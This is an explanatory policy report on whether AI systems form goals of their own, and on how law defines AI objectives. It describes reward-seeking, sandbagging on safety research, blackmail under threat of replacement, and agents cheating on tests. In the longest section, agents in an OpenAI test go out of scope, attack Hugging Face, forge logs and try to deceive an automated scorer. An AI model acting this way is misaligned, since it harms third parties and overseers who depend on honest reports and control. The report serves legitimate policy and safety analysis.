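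The late stage broke the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87 percent doesn't show that they taught the model to lie. The documents did change the other copy, which mostly kept the promise once it believed that the grader valued honesty. That is worrying in a different way, because it suggests that the model's good behavior depended on what it thought would score well.

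Højmark and colleagues also found a link with specification gaming when they compared an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of it trained in reward hacking. Beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. Training a model to game particular tests seems to make it more likely in general to do whatever it believes the grader will reward.

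These figures may not apply directly to products on sale, because the stages of o3 had no safety training and the authors limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and found no increase in siding with the grader. Olmo 3 probably went through much less of this training than o3, so the two results could both be right, but o3 is one training run from one company, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

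A theory of why traits spread would help researchers judge which result is more typical. Van der Weij and colleagues begin to develop one in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They observe that discussion of why some traits become more common in training relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and they propose a formula that breaks the change down into separate, measurable training pressures. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that with enough variety it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

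Suppose the developer in the coding illustration spreads the four rounds over four kinds of task, one round for each. A shortcut that works on only one kind is strengthened in only one round, and rises from 5 percent to 19 percent on that kind. A habit of working out what the grader checks, if it also starts at 5 percent and passes just as often, is strengthened in all four rounds and reaches 96 percent.

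This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where more varied training fixed the problem. Moving the coin around separates reaching the coin from reaching the wall, but the coin earns the reward wherever it is placed. Training on more kinds of task may therefore remove many narrow mistakes while strengthening the aim of getting the reward, which fits every task.

None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a larger family of aims that training could favor, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Developers can, for instance, tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer means defying them. The same training process can also strengthen good behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness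 to accept correction in realistic situations, to study whether the good behavior would carry over to tasks outside the training. Which traits a model develops depends on what the developer rewards and what the model already tended to do.

Reward-seeking matters for policy because it weakens a popular remedy, testing models before release. Safety tests are a form of grading, so a model that does what it expects graders to approve of will tend to pass them, even if it would behave worse when it thought nobody was checking.

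### Is "goal" the right word?

Margaryan, who reserves agency for beings with forethought and intention, would object to much of the language in this research. It is debatable, for example, whether the CoinRun agent had the goal of reaching the wall.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument for talking this way. People can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts or, with far less effort, from knowing what its designer made it for. For some systems, it works even better to assume that the system has certain beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behavior this way in a wide range of circumstances.

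John Searle, another philosopher, thought this confused having a desire with seeming to have one. People say that a dry lawn is thirsty, and this even helps them predict that the grass will do better after rain, but the lawn doesn't want anything. A different complaint is that the stance is too easy to apply. Anyone can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but this adds nothing to what they already knew from the wiring.

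Computer scientists have tried to answer the second complaint with tests. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues scored systems by how well one can predict their behavior by assuming they are trying to maximize something. With either approach, researchers can check whether a system is goal-directed without asking about its inner life, and the second approach treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

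By this standard, the evidence from CoinRun is weaker than its fame suggests. An agent that seeks the end of the level and an agent with a fixed habit of running right would both miss the coin. To tell them apart, one could build a level whose end lies to the left. An agent seeking the end would go left, while one with the habit would probably run into a wall. The word "goal" is useful only if it predicts the first result.

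The late stage of o3 does better on a test of this kind. Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about the consequences of breaking a promise, and its behavior changed to match. A habit of breaking promises would not respond to beliefs like that. Still, the experiment can't show whether the model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and their definition of reward-seeking leaves that question out. They also define reward-seeking relative to a particular kind of task, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on simple habits of politeness when it chats. A person's goals vary with the setting too, but usually less than that, so anyone who takes "goal" to mean a single hidden purpose behind everything a model does is going beyond the evidence.

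In other cases, researchers can't yet say whether the system has anything like a goal. *why do models task game* examines models that misreport the work they have done, mainly the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro. Their written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and in a typical line the model just announces a summary of its work. The study leaves open whether the models intend to deceive or follow a rule of thumb that happens to produce false reports. It also finds that models that cheat more on agentic tasks tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, which could reflect a general carelessness about truth or just their developers' priorities.

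Researchers who use such words often say they are making no claim about feelings. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, for example, uses "motivations" for features inside a model that shape its behavior, and says it does not mean felt desires or intentions of the human kind. Such disclaimers tend to be dropped by the time the research reaches a newspaper or a hearing, much as Francis's caveats about the word "tool" were.

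### What a policymaker needs to know

Officials don't need to resolve most of this dispute about what models want. For a policy problem to exist, a system has to predictably produce a result that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a model writes scheduling software that passes its tests because the model copied in the expected answers, and a hospital buys the software. Patients miss their appointments whether the model wanted a high score, followed a rule of thumb or wanted nothing. A regulator who knew how the model had been scored could have foreseen the risk.

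Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) similarly tells policymakers that the debate over AI consciousness distracts them from the more urgent problem of keeping AI's goals and methods consistent with human values. But it describes the danger as AI that obeys too well, saying that current systems "pursue the goals we give them with relentless efficiency". The CoinRun agent was given a good goal but learned a different one. The essay comes close to this possibility when it asks what happens if an AI learns that human approval matters more than being truthful. An official who took only its main message would work on better instructions, and might never ask whether a system had learned something nobody asked for.

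The right remedy depends on whether the model has a habit or a goal. If it has a habit of exploiting one flaw in the tests, the developer can repair the flaw and train the habit away. If it instead works out what each grader checks, it may respond to the repair by finding another flaw, and the developer will need checks the model can't anticipate. Developers can find out which it is by changing the tests, or the model's beliefs about them, and watching what the model does.

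## What have AI systems been observed to do beyond their instructions?

People who see AI as just a tool have little reason to expect that a capable system will respond to a harmless request by doing something harmful, or will do what its instructions forbid. Researchers have reported many such cases since 2025. The most serious was a break-in at a real company, and the least realistic took place at a fictional company where the experimenters wrote every email.

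### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 language models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the instructions gave the model a harmless goal, promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive would shut the model down and replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair as leverage, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose it in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

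None of the models resorted to blackmail when the company had no plan to replace them and did not oppose their goal. Instructing the models not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

Someone using the tool framing could have predicted that the models' behavior would depend heavily on the text they were given, which people wrote. But a user who asked a model to promote American industry would not have expected blackmail, and a user who had forbidden blackmail would have expected the model to comply.

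A few weeks later, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute criticized research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may just have been naming the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he studied the videotapes and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating signs his teachers had just made.

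Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger of AI "scheming", but they see similar faults in the research on it. They object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, build scenarios that lead a model toward bad behavior, often omit control conditions, and loosely use mental terms for behavior that may have a simpler explanation.

Lynch and colleagues ran each version many times, reported rates and included a control, so the complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit their study very well. The complaint about leading scenarios does apply, because the model was given little besides a deadline, an adversary and a secret, and its training text included plenty of stories in which that combination ends in blackmail. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this. They had deliberately closed off gentler solutions, and they noted that placing so many important facts side by side may have made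 blackmail unusually salient.

Defenders of staged tests can answer that engineers crash cars on purpose, and that a model with millions of users will eventually meet even unlikely situations. This holds if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but Claude Opus 4 may not. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The artificial setting may have encouraged blackmail by suggesting it, or discouraged it by revealing that it was a test, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger.

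METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, seems to share some of the skepticism. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the leading AI companies in which METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment.

### Ordinary tasks with a chance to cheat

Tests built around duller tasks avoid much of this problem. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, gives agents ordinary jobs and counts how often they cheat to finish them. An agent cheats, by Gray Swan's definition, when it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The results appear in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests that opened to the public in December 2026. The cheating test covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and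 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a software file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This resembles the invented case of the firm that asked for a lower storage bill and lost its backups. Someone using the tool framing would probably blame the instruction for not telling the agent to leave other teams' files alone.

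This is partly right, but all the models faced the same scenarios, and one cheated almost 80 times as often as another, so the user's instructions can't explain the difference. The developer's identity can't explain all of it either, because another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Most of the gap presumably comes from how the developers trained each model. An official who regarded AI as an ordinary product might accept this and ask for a quality standard, but one who thought only about users would have no reason to compare the models.

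The rates allow a fair comparison between models, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But the rates don't show how often agents cheat in daily use, because most jobs probably offer less temptation than scenarios designed to measure cheating.

Clearer instructions greatly reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating, while the strictest listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 percent under the first set to 8.5 percent under the strictest. But under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. The type of cheating also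 shifted, from looking up solutions on the web toward probing the systems that ran the test. A manager who thought of AI as a tool would have predicted the overall improvement, but not that some models would cheat more after being told not to.

Some of what researchers count as cheating may be honest confusion. After hacking tests, Britain's AI Security Institute asked models about their own conduct. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often maintained that the rules allowed it. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from those tests such as 9.1 percent for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Better instructions might have prevented some of that cheating. The 8.5 percent rate that Kouremetis found after an explicit ban is harder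 to explain as a misunderstanding.

### Worse work on safety research

A system can also depart from its instructions by doing less than it could. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented it as research to make models more capable. It did not disclose that it was doing less. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference.

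The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research looks sinister out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks refusing openly would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A researcher can argue with a refusal or reassign the task, but a researcher who unknowingly gets deliberately poor work may conclude that the idea was bad. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, which had grown during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

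Someone who thought of AI as a tool would probably not have run this comparison, because a tool works equally well whatever it is used for. The result also fits poorly with the theory that models simply pursue reward, because GPT-6 Astra left graded items undone. However, a gap of six percentage points in one model is modest evidence, and it comes only from the developer. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing it about its own product.

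### Incidents that nobody staged

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Of the 44 cases, 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Another 18 come from METR's own capability tests, and companies reported the remaining 2 anonymously. METR started the collection for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models.

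METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Overreach includes breaking out of a sandbox or using resources without permission. Deception includes lying to the user or choosing a method because it was less likely to be noticed. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

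The 44 cases don't show how common such behavior is. METR chose its own 18 because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions in which it had found cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents about its models. This share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, since its models do well on Gray Swan's cheating test. METR also used an Anthropic model to grade the severity of the cases. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones.

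METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It thought that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. The evidence that agents cut corners and lie about it is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they seek power.

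Someone using the tool framing might have expected the cut corners, since products often fail at jobs that are too hard for them, but would not have expected the product to hide the failure from its owner. Defenders of the framing can call the concealment a defect too, which may be sensible in law, but engineers looking for a defect usually assume that the product isn't producing false evidence about it.

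Tests can themselves do real harm. In August 2026, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that agents in AISI's hacking tests had taken unauthorized actions on the open internet. They contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. The models included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this fits the tool framing, which attributes harm to careless operators, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. But some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, and the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring them in real time.

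### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with the usual safety filters switched off, and agents in the test attacked Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

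*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI released a technical report on the same day. The following sequence draws on both reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs, stuck on tasks they cannot complete, start leaving each other notes in a software store that OpenAI's agents share |
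| June 26 | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, but they decide they need not stop it |
| July 4–6 | The store breaks down under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline and replaces it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the public internet |
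| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face locks them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended, three days after it had contacted the victim as a concerned customer.

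The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to break into through one specified weakness. To prove it succeeded, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told the agent to use only that weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

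Many agents had a task that was probably impossible, because the weakness they had to use could not lead to the flag. OpenAI had not intended this, and ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets may have the same problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board.

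OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a message board, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, assigned tasks to one another and developed conventions for asking permission and raising objections. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and copied private data and code. They were a small fraction of the agents in the test, but most of the others seem never to have used the board. Of the 533 agents active on it as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

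### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they reasoned that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they still had to make it look honestly earned. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had instead said that the models were trying to obtain the solutions to the test, and news reports repeated this, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

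In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. The agents were also mistaken about how they would be scored. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, and an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

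The early reports were partly right. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Most showed some interest in both. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

A company can keep agents from stealing answers by restricting access to the answers. It is harder to protect a grading process from agents that are studying how to deceive it, and the company relies on such processes to learn what its agents can do and how they behave.

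The agents also experimented with forging the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found forged entries, all of them small trials, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to hide from human reviewers.

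Many agents wrote in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting the misconduct, and none of them did so.

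Summerfield and colleagues would presumably urge caution about attributing motives and recognition to the agents, since a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behavior. But their objection to leading scenarios applies much less here, because nobody wrote Hugging Face into the scenario or arranged for the agents to find each other. The impossible tasks did push the agents toward cheating, but that was an accident, and users will also give agents impossible tasks by accident.

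The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. When one agent hesitated, another pressed it to go ahead, arguing that the information would save hundreds. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree, unless it had already given up on passing, as some had. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official channel and believes the habit spread to unapproved channels. If so, the cooperation, like the CoinRun agent's run to the wall, worked in training and carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

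OpenAI also reviewed its research model's training and found that cheating and probing off-limits systems became more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the timestamp and received the reward.

### How far to trust the account

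Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, up from the two planned. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence comes from the last week of that period. The limit excluded the first message board in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The investigators also agreed not to cover how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of what happened in training.

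OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the gaps they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions.

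The volume of evidence was probably a bigger problem for the investigators than OpenAI's influence. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. The split between 60 agents interested in the scorer and 30 interested in solutions is a rough estimate, because it comes from this AI analysis and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. There is better support for the finding that the agents already had a way to produce the flags, because one agent checked the method against a real flag and told the others that it worked.

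OpenAI argues that the incident came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. OpenAI also supplies its products with instructions and surrounding software that the test lacked, and in later experiments these could cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. But these protections for customers don't protect anybody from what happens inside the company before release, where the attack started. Developers also want persistence, which OpenAI calls crucial for complex tasks, so very persistent agents won't stay rare.

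Newer models may behave better. OpenAI built a test modeled on the incident, in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the protections customers get, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But GPT-6 Astra is also better at detecting tests. The newsletter Transformer reports that its reasoning mentions being in an evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Apollo Research thought this greatly reduced the value of its tests of the model. The zero rate may mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that the model recognized the test's purpose.

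An official guided by the tool framing could have foreseen some of what went wrong in July. People chose to test hacking without the usual filters, gave agents tasks that had no honest solution, connected the agents to a shared system and let a test continue after an alert. But the official would have looked for danger in the request, which was to attack a practice program by one permitted route. Nothing in that request pointed to Hugging Face, forged records or hundreds of agents working together.

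OpenAI's training runs contained better warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. Poor communication inside the company seems enough to explain that lapse. The tool framing is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had been studying reward hacking for a decade.

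## What do laws assume about who sets an AI system's goals?

OpenAI may have acted voluntarily when it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On August 10, 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local. California's definition of AI allows for goals that nobody wrote down, and legislators included loss of control among the dangers they wanted SB 53 to address, so an assumption that AI does only what people direct doesn't easily explain this gap in the law.

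### From "human-defined" to "implicit"

Many legal definitions of AI come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019, its members described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under this definition, people set the goal and the machine works out how to reach it. Arthur Samuel told Norbert Wiener roughly the same thing in 1960. The US Congress used the OECD's phrase in a statute that became law at the start of 2021, and the European Commission used it that April in its proposal for the EU's AI Act.

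In 2023, the OECD dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives" from its definition of an AI system. Under the revised definition, an AI system works out how to generate its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The final EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both follow the revision.

| Text | Year | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | 2019 | "human-defined objectives" |
| US federal statute (15 U.S.C. 9401) | 2021 | "human-defined objectives" |
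| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | 2021 | "human-defined objectives" |
| OECD revision | 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |

The OECD gave its reasons in an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. Programmers can state an objective outright, as when they tell a game-playing system to maximize its score. Other objectives are implicit in rules. A self-driving car may have a rule to stop at red lights, but nothing in its code that states the underlying objective of avoiding accidents. An objective can also be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate what people write. With some systems, nobody fully knows the objective in advance.

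In its memorandum, the OECD still holds that an AI system's objectives always trace back to a human who started the system's development, though it accepts that some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. The OECD thus kept the weaker causal claim that everything an AI system does goes back to human decisions, but no longer claims that someone chose the particular thing it did.

European lawmakers went slightly further. They noted in recital 12, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. In its 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission added that people can deduce implicit objectives from how a system behaves, and that these objectives can arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to get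 the coin, fits this description.

The American statute keeps the older wording, but few if any systems seem likely to escape regulation as a result. People chose the reward in CoinRun and the text that a language model learns to predict, so a court could find a human-defined objective in almost any trained system. A company might argue that its system stopped being AI in the legal sense once it began to pursue a goal of its own, but a judge would probably be reluctant to exclude the most worrying systems from a law on AI. Definitions like these determine which systems a law covers, while other clauses determine what developers have to look for and report.

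The definitions are also weak evidence of what lawmakers believed about AI. Drafters often copy a definition so that companies face the same terms in different countries, and probably few of the legislators who voted for these texts thought much about the word "implicit".

### Sorting systems by purpose

The EU Act's treatment of AI as a tool is easier to see in its reliance on "intended purpose", the use a provider says a system is meant for. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while software that uses the same methods to rank vacation photos is not.

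Sorting by purpose works well for most tools. The maker of a ladder can't know everything that buyers will do with it, but can say what it is for, test it for that use and print a warning on the side. The danger from software that scores people depends mostly on whether the score is used to set a prison sentence or pick a playlist. Sorting by purpose also spares regulators from examining every program on the market.

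General AI agents fit the scheme poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible for it have clearly separate roles. An agent that can write code, send emails and spend money has no single purpose for its provider to state, and its risks depend on which tools and accounts a customer connects to it.

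One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. It also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when somebody pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Selling snacks is not on the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so the Act's strictest duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent like this, regardless of what it did with its email account.

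Because providers write the description that determines a system's category, they also have an incentive to word it so that the system isn't classed as high-risk. The Commission addressed this in draft guidelines in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

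The draft deals with what customers might do with an agent, but an agent may also do something no customer asked for. The Act calls a departure from the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The part about other AI systems might cover agents that cause one another to act in unintended ways. But the term fits poorly when an agent deletes a firm's only backups on its own, because the firm was using the agent for exactly the purpose its provider intended.

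Providers of high-risk systems must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. But Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's performance measures (accuracy, robustness and consistency) suit image recognition much better than agents. If an agent allocates scarce housing aid, for example, there may be no single correct decision to score it against. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the model understood its assigned goal correctly but pursued it by means that no reasonable user would have wanted, so a regulator could check it for errors and find very few.

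In June 2026, the EU postponed these obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

### Rules for the models underneath

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations and based them on what a model can do rather than on its provider's stated purpose. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk.

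In this part of the Act, lawmakers considered systems that might not do what people want. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside deliberate misuse, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

Recitals create no duties by themselves, but the Act's Code of Practice turns this one into specific tasks. Following the Code is voluntary, and companies that do so are presumed to comply with the Act. Signatories must assess at least four risks for each of their most capable models: loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible sources.

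Gardhouse and colleagues point out that, under the Code, providers must also test a model as part of an agent with tools and consider whether AI systems might collude with one another. An OpenAI team that took the possibility of collusion seriously would have had good reason to worry about the agents' message board in May.

The EU AI Act treats AI much like a tool in its rules on high-risk systems and more like an agent in its rules on the largest models. The same lawmakers adopted both sets of rules, which counts against the theory that the tool framing keeps them from seeing risks that start inside a system. The rules on models came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the product's prominence probably did more to change European law than any new way of framing AI.

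### Naming AI that acts against instructions

California's legislators addressed the possibility more directly. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law as enacted, lists three ways the model could do so. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

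Extortion normally requires intent, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a model that threatens to expose an affair intends anything. The wording of SB 53 largely avoids this argument because it has people judge the act as if a person had done it.

In the findings at the start of the law, California's legislators wrote of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and loss of control presumably counts as a malfunction. People usually use that word for a faulty machine rather than an agent. The legislators evidently could think of AI as a machine that goes wrong and still plan for one that evades control.

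Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Every three months by default, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement covers unreleased models, but the word "any" weakens it, because a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report.

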